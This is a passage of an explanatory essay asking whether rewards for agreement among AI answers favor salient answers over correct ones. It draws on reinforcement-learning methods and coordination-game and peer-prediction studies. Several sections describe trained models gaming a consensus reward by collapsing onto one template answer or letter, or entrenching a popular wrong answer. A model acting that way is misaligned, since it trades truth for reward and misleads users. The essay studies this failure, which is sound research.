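# Do rewards for agreement favor focal answers over correct ones?

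## What it means to reward agreement

A consensus-based reward, or agreement reward, is a training signal that reinforces an AI model's answer when it matches other answers, which may come from the same model, different models or a panel of AI judges. Training does not check whether the answer is correct. Most of these methods date from 2025 and 2026, and researchers have tried them mainly on large language models answering mathematics, science and medical questions, with no answer key used in training.

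### How reinforcement learning adjusts a language model

A language model can give different replies to the same question because it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and a program samples from those probabilities until the reply is complete. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to each question. A "rollout" is one sampled answer together with the reasoning that leads to it.

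Training repeats a short loop. The policy produces a group of rollouts for one question. A reward function gives each rollout a number, commonly 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An update then changes the model's parameters, the many numerical weights that fix its probabilities. The size and direction of the push on each rollout depend on its advantage, which Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, write as

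$$A(y) = r(y) - \bar r,$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward of rollout $y$ and $\bar r$ is the average reward the policy earns on that question. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model.

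Many of the methods below use a version of this called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, this gives advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58. Developers often also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before training.

Information about the truth enters this loop only through $r$. It normally comes from a gold label (the known correct answer) or from a checker, such as a program that runs submitted code against tests. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) write in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that labels are scarce because people must be paid to produce them, and because reliable ones become hard to get at any price as models reach or pass human experts in a specialty. Checkers cover only narrow areas. In *Compute as Teacher*,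 Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) list health advice, open conversation and creative writing among the tasks where several replies may be good, experts can disagree and no program can check the answer.

Another, more practical reason to reward agreement is that it requires no labels, so a model could train on the new, unlabeled questions it receives in use.

### Who must agree

Rewarding agreement builds on self-consistency, a technique in which a model answers a question many times and returns the most frequent answer. Researchers showed in 2022 that this improves the model's performance. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes how test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) then turned this vote among answers into a training signal. Later methods changed where the votes come from.

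- Samples from one model: the model answers a question many times, and rollouts that give the most frequent answer earn the reward. This is the method of Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*.
- Answers to paraphrases: the model answers a question and a reworded version of it, and the winning answer to each wording serves as the label for the other. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, train models this way on mathematics.
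- Different models: several models vote together, and each earns a reward for matching the joint result. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, use four models from four developers.
- Panels of judges: several AI judges score a rollout, and the training combines their scores into one reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, do this with pairs of judges on medical and scientific questions.
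- Agents after a debate: copies of one model answer, read one another's reasoning and answer again, and the majority after the last round sets the reward. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, use three copies and two rounds.

The simplest of these rewards is also the one that researchers have studied most. Let $N$ rollouts end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. The majority-vote reward is

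$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat a, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf 1[a_j = a].$$

The sum counts the votes for answer $a$, and $\hat a$ is the answer with the most votes. Despite the name, $\hat a$ does not need a majority, so "plurality answer" is more exact. If four answers have 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent of the rollouts, the rollouts that gave the 30 percent answer receive the full reward. Zuo and colleagues draw 64 rollouts for the vote and train on 32 of them. They repeat the vote at every step with the updated model, so the standard of correctness changes with the policy, whereas a gold label stays fixed.

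A graded variant rewards each rollout with the share of the other rollouts that agree with it. In a group of 16 where nine agree, each of the nine gets 8/15 instead of 1, and a rollout in a minority of three gets 2/15 instead of 0. Hwang and Hwang (2026) analyze both versions in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*

The five families differ considerably in how independent the agreeing parties are. Rewording a question removes agreement that depends on one phrasing, but the same model still gives all the answers. *CPC-GRPO* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses paraphrases without a vote, rewarding a response more when the model also assigns it a high probability under the other phrasings. In a debate, the agents read each other's responses before their final answers are counted, so those answers are not independent. The argument for debate is that answers which persist through discussion rest on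 stronger reasoning.

Models from different developers come closest to giving independent answers. Yuan and colleagues weight each model's votes by how consistently it repeats its own favorite answer, so a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer gets extra weight. But on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, consistency correlated with accuracy at between 0.89 and 0.99 for all four models. This may not hold on questions with a popular wrong answer.

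Panels of judges fit the definition more loosely, since a rollout has to satisfy the judges and need not match any other rollout. Agreement between judges matters when their scores are combined. Liu and colleagues have each judge grade against a written list of criteria. If two judges differ by more than a set threshold, the training replaces the rollout's reward with the group average, so its advantage is zero and it has no influence. In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (2025), the models being trained are the panel. They grade one another's answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the average is the reward.

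Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as a number or a letter. For health advice, where no two replies have the same wording, Jayalath and colleagues reward rollouts for agreeing with a reference reply based on all the rollouts. A frozen copy of the original model reads the rollouts, writes the reference, and turns it into a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as "recommends consulting a healthcare provider". These criteria look like a checker's, but they come from the model's own samples. A separate judge checks each rollout against the list, and a rollout that meets four of five criteria gets 0.8.

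### Why agreement might track truth, and why it might not

Rewarding agreement can favor correct answers because a question often has only one right answer but many wrong ones. If several parties answer separately and make different mistakes, their correct answers will match while their wrong answers will differ. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gives this as the reason agreement among independently trained models picks out correct answers. The correct answer doesn't need a majority. With 30 percent of the votes, it wins if the other 70 percent is split among ten wrong answers at 7 percent each, but loses if the 70 percent all goes to one wrong answer.

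So the result depends on how the models' errors are distributed. Yuan and colleagues formalize the hopeful case, in which each model's output is the truth plus its own bias, and the biases are independent and average out to zero. As the number of models grows, the average bias shrinks toward zero and the center of the vote moves to the truth. The proof is valid, but it relies almost entirely on the assumption about the biases. They defend this assumption by pointing out that their models have different makers, designs and training data. Averaging more models would not remove a bias that they all share.

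The case is even weaker with a single model, because 64 rollouts are all draws from the same policy. More draws give a better estimate of which answer that policy favors, but they don't make that answer correct. Liu likewise points out that resampling one model repeats its mistake until it looks like a majority answer.

Separate attempts may also agree on a conventional answer, such as a famous name, a round number or a textbook mistake. Game theorists call an answer focal when people converge on it because it stands out, whether or not it is true. Liu found that all the models on a panel gave the same wrong answer on 0.4 percent of MATH-500 problems and 14.3 percent of questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice general-knowledge test. Part of that gap arises because wrong answers match more often when there are only ten options than when any number is possible. Economists have long worried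 about the same problem when paying people for reports, and have designed scoring rules, known as peer prediction, to address it.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Critics of agreement rewards make at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often quoted as if it supported another.

The mildest claim is that the consensus is sometimes wrong. It concerns the model before any training, and testing it takes only sampled answers and an answer key. Hardly anyone disputes it. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that on complex reasoning tasks the correct answer is not always the most frequent, and that the majority can reflect a systematic bias. How often this happens varies widely by subject. In Liu's experiments, a vote among twelve samples from the model Qwen3-235B was right on 95.2 percent of MATH-500 problems but only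 33.3 percent of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At least one of the twelve samples was correct on 53.0 percent of the GPQA questions, so on about one question in five the model produced the right answer but the vote did not select it.

A stronger claim is that training strengthens a wrong consensus. When a popular wrong answer earns the reward, the update makes it more likely, so it gets a larger share of the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such an answer "false-popular" and describes its vote share growing over rounds. He and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the process, that the policy ends up giving only the answer that won the first vote, whether or not it is correct.

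Wrong votes alone, however, do not show that training has entrenched an error. The proof treats one question at a time, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update on one changes its answers to others. A model can receive many wrong rewards and still get better overall. Shafayat and colleagues found that, in the early stages, training on majority votes worked about as well as training on gold labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) seeks an explanation by examining whether the reward errors across a whole batch of questions share a component. Showing that training has entrenched an error therefore requires recording the initial vote on particular questions and following those questions through a run.

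The most serious claim is that training creates a new consensus with no relation to the truth. The winning answer need not have been popular on that question at the start. This is possible because the reward is at its maximum whenever all rollouts on a question agree, so a policy that answers "B" to everything earns the same maximum reward as one that answers every question correctly. Shafayat and colleagues saw something close to this in long runs, where the model ended its output with the same "template" answer almost regardless of the question. Hwang and Hwang trained a small model on 64 ten-option questions, and its answers to most of them drifted to the same letter. This end state is usually called collapse, meaning that a policy puts nearly all its probability on one answer, or one kind of answer, to every question. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse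 to the coupling between questions that share parameters.

Rollouts can all agree on a fixed letter without using the question, which makes this different from agreeing on a common misconception. Evidence that models fall for popular errors does not show that they will settle on a fixed letter, and a run that collapses onto "B" provides little evidence about whether popular errors are favored over correct answers.

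### Sydney and Canberra

To illustrate these differences, suppose someone asks a large group of people for the capital of Australia, and 70 percent say Sydney and 30 percent say Canberra. Canberra is correct, but Sydney is bigger and much better known abroad.

The same figures can describe a policy, in this case a language model that answers "Sydney" in 70 percent of its rollouts and "Canberra" in the rest. Current models know the capital of Australia, so the question stands in for harder ones that they get wrong. The gold label is Canberra, but the plurality answer is Sydney. Because the model gives only two answers, every error is "Sydney", and the argument that separate mistakes will scatter doesn't apply.

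At this stage nobody in the group is trying to match anybody else, so everyone gives the answer they believe, whether that is Sydney or Canberra. The people who say Canberra have no reason yet to switch.

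## Why players who must match choose salient answers

Suppose an organizer now pairs each of these people with a stranger from the group and pays both a dollar if their answers match. The partners cannot talk, and nobody checks whether their answers are correct. Economists call this a pure coordination game. The players choose from the same options, and both receive the same prize if their choices match, whichever option they choose, and nothing if they differ.

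### Every answer is an equilibrium

In such a game, a player who thinks the partner will say A with probability $p$ and B otherwise can expect to win $p$ dollars by saying A and $1-p$ dollars by saying B. A is therefore the better choice whenever $p$ is above one half. Whether A is true matters only if it affects what the partner will say.

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If both players say A, either would lose the dollar by switching, so "both say A" is an equilibrium. The same holds for every other option, so a game with $n$ options has at least $n$ equilibria, all with the same payoff. It also has one in which both players choose at random with equal probabilities and match, on average, once in $n$ attempts. This equilibrium is fragile because if one player leans even slightly toward an option, the other does best by always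 choosing it.

The payoffs give no reason to expect one answer over another. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) cites the conclusion of game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten that purely rational players choosing among $n$ answers would match with probability $1/n$, no better than chance. Real people match far more often.

### How people manage to match

The best-known explanation comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people look for an option that stands out and that they expect the other person to notice too. He called this a focal point. In one informal test, respondents had to name the same side of a coin as a partner, and 36 out of 42 said heads. In another, they had to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place, and the most common choice was Grand Central Station.

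Heads and Grand Central are useful answers because both players have the same associations with them, even though heads pays no more than tails and Grand Central is no better a place to meet than many others. Those shared associations depend on who is playing. Schelling later told the Richmond Fed that many of the respondents were students at Yale in the 1950s, and explained their choice by the habits of New England students at the time. Their trains from New Haven arrived at Grand Central. Tourists might well have chosen the Empire State Building.

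Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, ran a controlled experiment to separate what people like from what they choose in order to match. They put the same open questions to two groups. The 88 people in the first group just picked an answer. The 90 in the second tried to give the same answer as an unknown partner, and earned money if they succeeded. Wang's lecture notes, *Coordination* (2025), tabulate the most common answers.

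| Question | Top answer when picking | Top answer when matching |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 1971 (8.0%) | 1990 (61.1%) |
| A flower | Rose (35.2%) | Rose (66.7%) |
| A date | December 25 (5.7%) | December 25 (44.4%) |
| A number | 7 (11.4%) | 1 (40.0%) |
| A color | Blue (38.6%) | Red (58.9%) |
| A boy's name | John (9.1%) | John (50.0%) |

The matching group's answers were much more concentrated on every question. For example, two random members of that group had about a 37 percent chance of both saying 1990, while two random pickers had about a 0.5 percent chance of both saying 1971.

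The incentive to match made the existing favorite more popular for flowers, dates and names, but produced a different favorite for numbers, colors and years. This change counts against the simplest theory of focal points, in which players predict which answer would stand out to a partner and give that answer. Players who followed that theory and predicted correctly would have said 7 and blue, the favorites without the incentive. People who say 1 seem to be looking for a number that a partner could also work out, because there is only one first number, whereas lucky numbers vary from person to person.

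In another result that Bardsley and Ule discuss, players choose from four options labeled 10, 10, 10 and 9, and if they match, each earns the number on the label. They most often choose 9, even though the other options pay more. Nothing distinguishes the three 10s, so two players who both want a 10 will pick the same one only a third of the time, for an expected payoff of 3.33. Because the 9 stands out, both players can choose it and earn 9 each.

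One explanation is that players ask "what should we do?" instead of "what will my partner do?", which economists call team reasoning. They look for the rule that would work best if both followed it, then follow it. A rival explanation is that they assume their partner chooses at random and pick the best response. The two theories usually predict the same choices, so Bardsley and Ule ran a game that separates them. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each wins that amount, and if they differ, each loses the larger of the two. Against a partner who chooses at random, 2 or 3 is best, with an expected loss of 5.2, while 10 has an expected loss of 8. But players who reason as a team should both choose 10. Team reasoning was the most common behavior, although much of the play fitted neither theory.

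Whether the truth can be focal depends on how players try to match. A player who copies the answer they expect from most others will do so even when it is wrong, but a pair that looks for a good common rule could settle on "say what is true", as long as both expect it to work.

### What someone who knows the answer should say

In the Australian example, one woman knows that the capital is Canberra and also knows how the group's answers divide. If the others answer honestly, she has a 70 percent chance of matching a random partner by saying Sydney and a 30 percent chance by saying Canberra. Saying Sydney therefore earns her 70 cents on average, and saying Canberra earns her 30. The organizer doesn't pay for correct answers, so she loses nothing by giving a wrong one.

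Each person who switches to Sydney makes answering honestly less profitable for the rest. When half of those who know the answer have switched, Canberra matches only 15 percent of the time. When all of them have switched, every pair matches, and nobody can tell from the answers that 30 percent of the group knew the correct one.

"Everyone says Canberra" is also an equilibrium, with the same reward, but the group has no easy way to reach it. People who know that the answer is Canberra usually also know that others will say Sydney, so they can switch to match them. Those who believe the answer is Sydney have no reason to think of Canberra, so the switching pulls the group toward the wrong answer.

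Paying partly for accuracy helps, but less once the others have switched to Sydney. Let a share $r$ of the dollar depend on matching and the remaining $1-r$ on being right. While the others still answer honestly, Canberra is worth $(1-r)+0.3r$ to her and Sydney is worth $0.7r$, so she lies only if $r$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Once everyone else says Sydney, Canberra is worth $1-r$ and Sydney is worth $r$, so the threshold drops to one half. With $r=0.6$, she would tell the truth while the others did, but would say Sydney once everyone else did.

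### Guessing what others will guess

Players who must match others use the same reasoning that John Maynard Keynes described in *The General Theory* (1936), where he compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average preferences of all the readers. A competitor who wants to win ignores their own taste and thinks about everyone else's. But the others are doing this too, so a cleverer competitor tries to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and Keynes thought some people went further still. Economists now use "beauty contest" for any game that pays players for guessing what the others will choose.

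In 1995 the economist Rosemarie Nagel published an experiment that showed these steps. Groups of 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and in one version the person closest to two thirds of the average won. Someone who doesn't think about the others might choose any number, so the average would be 50. Someone who thinks one step ahead expects this and chooses two thirds of 50, or about 33. A second step leads to about 22, and further steps lead toward 0, the only equilibrium. In the first round the average was about 37, with clusters of choices near 33 and 22, so most people had thought one or two steps ahead. The winning number was around 25, and a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost by overestimating how far the others would reason. When the groups repeated the game, their choices fell toward 0.

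Nagel's game has a single equilibrium, and each step of reasoning brings a player closer to it. In the question about Australia, a player settles on an answer after one step. Someone at the lowest level gives the answer they believe. Someone one level up sees that most people believe the answer is Sydney and says Sydney. A player at the second level expects even more people to say Sydney and gives the same answer, as does everyone above, so further reasoning doesn't lead back to Canberra.

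### The pull of what everyone can see

Many real judgments are estimates rather than choices between two names, and players usually care about accuracy as well as matching. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin published a model of this case in 2002. It gives a formula for how much of their own knowledge players will ignore.

A large number of players each report an estimate of an unknown quantity $\theta$. They all see one public signal $y$, which equals $\theta$ plus a random error. Each player $i$ also sees a private signal $x_i$, which equals $\theta$ plus an error of their own. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, so a precise signal is usually close to the truth. The public signal has precision $a$ and each private signal has precision $b$. Players put weight $r$ on being close to the others and $1-r$ on being close to $\theta$, and the best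 report is then

$$g_i = (1-r)\,\mathbb E_i[\theta] + r\,\mathbb E_i[\bar g],$$

where $\bar g$ is the average report and $\mathbb E_i$ means what player $i$ expects given the two signals.

To solve this, suppose everyone else gives weight $w$ to their private signal and $1-w$ to the public one. With many players the private errors cancel out, so the average report is $w\theta+(1-w)y$. Player $i$'s own best estimate of $\theta$ is $(ay+bx_i)/(a+b)$. Substituting both into the equation above, the weight that player $i$ should give to $x_i$ comes out as $(1-r+rw)\,b/(a+b)$. In equilibrium everyone uses the same weight, so this must equal $w$, which gives

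$$w = \frac{b(1-r)}{a+b(1-r)}.$$

Suppose the two signals are equally accurate, with $a=b=1$. A player who cares only about accuracy has $r=0$ and gives each signal a weight of 1/2. With $r=0.8$, the player gives the private signal a weight of 1/6 and the public signal 5/6. The public signal gains weight because it helps predict the other players' reports, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. The private signal is useful only for estimating $\theta$.

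As a result, the reports agree more but are less accurate. Their variance around their average falls from 1/4 to 1/36, while their mean squared distance from the truth rises from 0.50 to 0.72. An observer who saw the reports but not $\theta$ could easily take the narrower spread as a sign of greater accuracy.

A public signal can still bring players closer to the truth than private signals alone. In a 2006 comment on the model, the economist Lars Svensson pointed out that it does so when the two signals are equally precise. Without the public signal, the error in this example would be 1.00. But if the private signals are ten times as precise as the public one and $r$ is still 0.8, adding the public signal raises the error from 0.10 to about 0.16.

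For any $r$ below 1, the reports still carry some private information. A reward for agreement alone corresponds to $r=1$, where the weight on private signals is zero. The model then has many solutions, because any number is an equilibrium if everyone reports it, as in the coin game.

With language models, a public signal is like whatever all the rollouts share, such as the wording of the question or a common association from the training data. A private signal is like the reasoning in one rollout. The comparison is loose, because the reward can push a model toward shared answers during training even if the model never reasons about other players.

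### Language models told to match

Researchers have also asked language models to play these games on purpose. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the instructions, the model just picked an option, guessed what a partner had picked, or tried to match a partner who was also trying to match. Each question ran 90 times, with the options in three orders.

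The measure of success is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives a score of 1, and complete agreement on one of five options gives 5. The table lists average scores for people and for the larger Llama and Qwen models.

| Questions and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
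| Amsterdam, matching | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, matching | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

On the matching task, the models did about as well as people or better, but the picking rows suggest that they did so differently. People who merely picked were close to random, and their scores rose by 65 and 82 percent when they tried to match. The models' scores rose by only 8 to 13 percent, because they already gave similar answers when nobody had asked them to. Most of their agreement therefore came from shared habits, and thinking about a partner added little.

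These scores also overstate the models' performance somewhat, because the "players" in the Llama column are repeated runs of three closely related models, while the people were separate individuals. On the Nottingham questions, people clearly did better than a more mixed group of Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's open models.

On some questions, people and models found different answers salient. When the options were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. On a list of years, people tended to choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number on the list. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida, while the models mostly chose whichever option came first. In some responses,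 the reason given was that another language model would probably do the same. Choosing the first option produces a match if both models see the options in the same order, but the experiment shuffled them.

Small changes to the prompt changed the focal point. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to think of what a person from Nottingham would like to do, they chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74 out of 5 on that question. When the prompt recommended choosing an option unlike the others, they switched from the first place listed to Ontario, the only one outside the United States. More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning settings, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote longer and more elaborate justifications but often still chose the first option.

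Without a list to choose from, models have to find the focal answer themselves. An informal forum experiment gave five reasoning models from different companies 75 short prompts, such as "a capital in Europe", and offered each model a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer, up to 4 points per prompt. GPT-5 averaged 1.84, and the others were between 1.64 and 1.71, so a typical pair of models matched on about 43 percent of the prompts. The models did well on concrete prompts with a famous example, such as "a capital in Europe", which produced "Paris". They also agreed on "pond" when asked for a minor lake. But they did not all agree on "a moon" or "an island", though these might seem to have obvious answers. The experiment had no human players for comparison.

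Models can also match by building up a convention. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 kinds of games over several rounds, and the models could see the earlier moves. Their coordination rates were all between 0.62 and 0.85, a narrow range for models from seven developers. The options had arbitrary labels such as "J" and "F", which gave players little reason to favor one over another, but after the first match they had a precedent to follow. These rates therefore measure both how well models find a pattern and how well they keep to it.

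None of these questions had a single correct answer. Paris is a capital in Europe, so models that agreed on it weren't wrong. The tests show that models share a sense of what stands out, that this sense partly differs from people's, and that the order of a list can be enough to determine it. They don't show whether models would abandon an answer they know to be true. Testing that requires questions of fact, like those economists have used with people paid to agree.

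### When the truth is the focal answer

The correct answer can also be the salient one. If two strangers must give the same answer to "what is 17 times 23?", both will probably say 391. They would earn the same reward by agreeing on 400, but 391 is the number both can work out separately. People are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer separately unless many of them make the same mistake.

An online essay, *Speaking Truth to Power Is a Schelling Point*, argues more broadly for honesty as a rule. It imagines a group that wants an accurate picture of the world but loses grant money when it records truths that offend the emperor. The group could decide to hide any truth that would reduce its chances of success by more than some percentage. But no particular percentage stands out, and each compromise distorts the beliefs the group will use to decide on the next one. The only natural stopping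 points are to tell the whole truth or to do anything for the money short of outright lying.

Under this argument, honesty has a special status, but so does the opposite policy. Commenters on the essay raised other problems. One pointed out that American law protects free speech with many exceptions and has not slid to either extreme. Another said that hardly any organization sits at either supposed stopping point. A third doubted that "the whole truth" is a clear enough rule to follow, since nobody has time to write down every inconvenient thought. Groups that can talk and build traditions may also settle on compromises that strangers could never find independently.

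On a single question of fact, a player who wants to match should give the true answer if they expect it to be their partner's most likely answer. If 95 percent of geographers would name Canberra as the capital of Australia, a geographer paired with another geographer should say Canberra. Two members of the general public may both know that the capital is Canberra, but if each believes the other has probably never heard of it, both will say Sydney. To match on Canberra, each would have to know that the other knows the answer and expect the other to give it.

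How well salient answers perform depends on whether the truth is salient, as a test with missing hikers illustrates. Aharon and colleagues showed a model maps from 65 real searches and asked where the hiker would be found. Several versions of the prompt told the model to favor places that stand out, such as a trail junction or a shoreline. The best of these prompts reduced the average error by only 11 meters over all 65 cases. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had been found near a prominent feature, it reduced the error from 2,580 to 2,410 meters. This larger improvement is unsurprising, because the cases were sorted using the hikers' true locations. A search team wouldn't know in advance which kind of case it had, and neither would a developer who rewards agreement on questions without an answer key.

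Even when truth is focal, players who report what they believe don't always match. Suppose two players do this, each is right 90 percent of the time independently of the other, and they never give the same wrong answer. They match on 81 percent of questions. If they instead always choose the first option, and see the options in the same order, they match on every question. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium because everyone gives the same report whatever they know. Strangers who play once may not reach it, because always choosing the last option would work equally well and they have no way to agree on which rule to use. Players who meet repeatedly can find such a rule by trial and error.

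## What happens when people are paid to agree on facts

In 2003, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University launched the ESP Game, an online game in which strangers scored points for agreeing on a description of an image they could both see. As von Ahn and Dabbish explain in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), they wanted short image descriptions for search engines and software for blind people, and computers could not yet write them reliably. The game's scoring is a form of output agreement, a payment rule that rewards two people when their reports are identical.

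### The ESP Game

The server paired players at random and showed both partners the same image. Each typed words without seeing the other's guesses, and once both had typed the same word, they scored and moved on to the next image. They had two and a half minutes for up to 15 images. Players were told to think like their partner but were never asked to describe the image.

In four months, 13,630 players produced almost 1.3 million labels, and the labels were good. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed 15 people who had never played the game a set of 20 images, each with the first six labels that pairs of players had agreed on. On average, they said they would use 5.1 of the six labels to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and that 0.1 had nothing to do with the image. Another 15 people wrote their own descriptions of 20 images, and for every image the game's labels included the three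 words they used most.

Players could have scored faster by typing "a" for every image, but they had no way to arrange this with a stranger. The image was the only thing the two had in common. Von Ahn and Dabbish worried that someone might publish such a trick on a popular website. One defense was to pair players with recordings of earlier games, whose answers would predate the trick.

### True but obvious labels

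Google bought a license for the game in 2006 and ran its own version until September 2011, according to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013). *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) examined labels from that version and found few mistakes but a lot of repetition. More than 10 percent of the labels were colors, and 81 percent of the images labeled "guy" also had the label "man". A player who recognizes an oak gains little by typing "oak", because the partner is more likely to type "tree" or "green".

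*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 payment rules, gives the example of a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx. If the player's partner probably won't recognize it, "lynx" is the better answer. The review cites a 2014 theoretical result that output agreement can at best collect what the players know in common.

Von Ahn and Dabbish had expected general words to come first, so they made each word a pair agreed on off-limits to later pairs who saw the same image. The forbidden words appeared on the screen. With "car" forbidden, players would have to think of something more specific.

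Robertson and colleagues tested how well this worked by writing a program that played without access to the image. It ranked words by how common they were as labels and how often they had appeared alongside the forbidden words. When the forbidden words included "car" and "suv", for example, it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". Over 205 games with human partners, the program matched on 69 percent of all images and on 81 percent of images with at least one forbidden word. The match usually came on the human's second or third word, so the program wasn't relying on partners running out of ideas.

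These percentages imply that the program matched on only about one in ten of the 230 images that had no forbidden words. Without a list, it had to try the most common labels, and a partner who was looking at the image rarely typed them. So most of its success came from the list. The forbidden words stopped players from repeating a label, but they also gave both players clues about what kind of word was likely to come next. By the program's estimates, an image's fifth label was roughly three times as predictable as its first.

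Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, show that the game's scoring should lead players to type obvious labels. In their model, each player chooses how hard to think and then what order to type words in. Low effort brings to mind only the most common words that fit the image, while high effort draws on all the words that fit. If every match earns the same score and players prefer to match early, it is an equilibrium for both to make little effort and type the most common words first. This holds unless all words are equally common. Low effort is also the best response to a partner who thinks hard but still types common words first.

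If players care about matching on rare words and not about speed, typing the rarest words first becomes an equilibrium when both have made the same effort. Under some further assumptions about word frequencies and points, high effort does too. Jain and Parkes did not test this on people. Google awarded between 50 and 150 points depending on how specific a word was, but the differences were too small to matter much. When Robertson and colleagues had their program aim for points instead of matches, it chose the same first word 95 percent of the time.

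### The candy experiment

In the ESP Game, strangers could match most easily by saying something true. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, studied a game where people could also match by ignoring what they had seen. About 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, played for a dollar plus a bonus equal to their average earnings per round.

The workers played the role of children collecting candy on Halloween. Each round, a group visited a house that was equally likely to be one of two types. Both types gave out M&M's and gummy bears, but M&M's made up 20 percent of the candies at one type and 70 percent at the other. Each player privately received one candy and told a clown which kind it was. The clown could not check these claims, and paid each player based on how their claim compared with the others'. Players stayed in the same group throughout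 and could see a summary of earlier claims, but could not talk to each other.

One version used output agreement. Groups of three played 20 rounds, and players earned $1.50 for each claim that matched the claim of another player chosen at random, and $0.10 for each that didn't.

Honesty is an equilibrium in this game, meaning that each player does best by telling the truth if the others do. A player who receives M&M's can infer that the house is probably the type with more of them, so another player has a 59 percent chance of having received M&M's too. For a player with gummy bears, the chance of a match is 66 percent. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) point out that paying for agreement is not enough to make people honest if they expect to be in the minority, like the woman who knows that the capital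 of Australia is Canberra. The candy game avoided this problem, so its design was more favorable to honesty.

Even so, by the last round fewer than 4 percent of the groups had settled on telling the truth, while 36 percent had settled on claiming gummy bears whatever they received. Honest players could expect about $0.98 a round, whereas players in a group that always made the same claim earned $1.50 each. Always claiming M&M's would have paid just as well, but gummy bears became the focal answer because they were slightly more common, at 55 percent of the candies overall. In the exit survey, players said they had chosen gummy bears for that reason.

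In another version, matching on M&M's paid $1.50 and matching on gummy bears paid $1.20. The share of groups in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8 percent at the start to about 46 percent at the end. This payment rule belongs to a family called peer prediction, which pays people for what their reports reveal about other reports. Its designers ensured that honesty was an equilibrium, but not that people would choose it.

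Gao and colleagues then tried to make the uninformative equilibria less attractive, using groups of four. Under one payment rule, there was no equilibrium in which all four players made the same claim. Another rule paid each player only $0.15 if all four made the same claim, compared with an expected $0.50 for honesty. Both rules kept nearly all groups from settling on a single claim, but no group settled on honesty. Under the first rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to choosing at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the payment table rewarded.

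A final group of 411 people played alone and received $0.90 a round whatever they said. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round.

This comparison probably makes paying for agreement look worse than it is. The people on flat pay saw no one else's claims, so pay was not the only difference between the groups. The instructions presented a false claim as perfectly acceptable, and Kong and colleagues note that the instructions gave no hint that honesty would pay if everyone was honest, which a real survey organizer would want to mention. Players also needed no effort to find the truth, since each already had the candy. When honest reports take work, people on flat pay have no financial reason to do it, and Gao and colleagues accept that the result could differ in that case.

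### Paying forecasters to predict other forecasters

Forecasting is a task of this kind, because a good answer takes research. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) wanted forecasts on questions that nobody can settle in time to pay people, such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and paying each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast.

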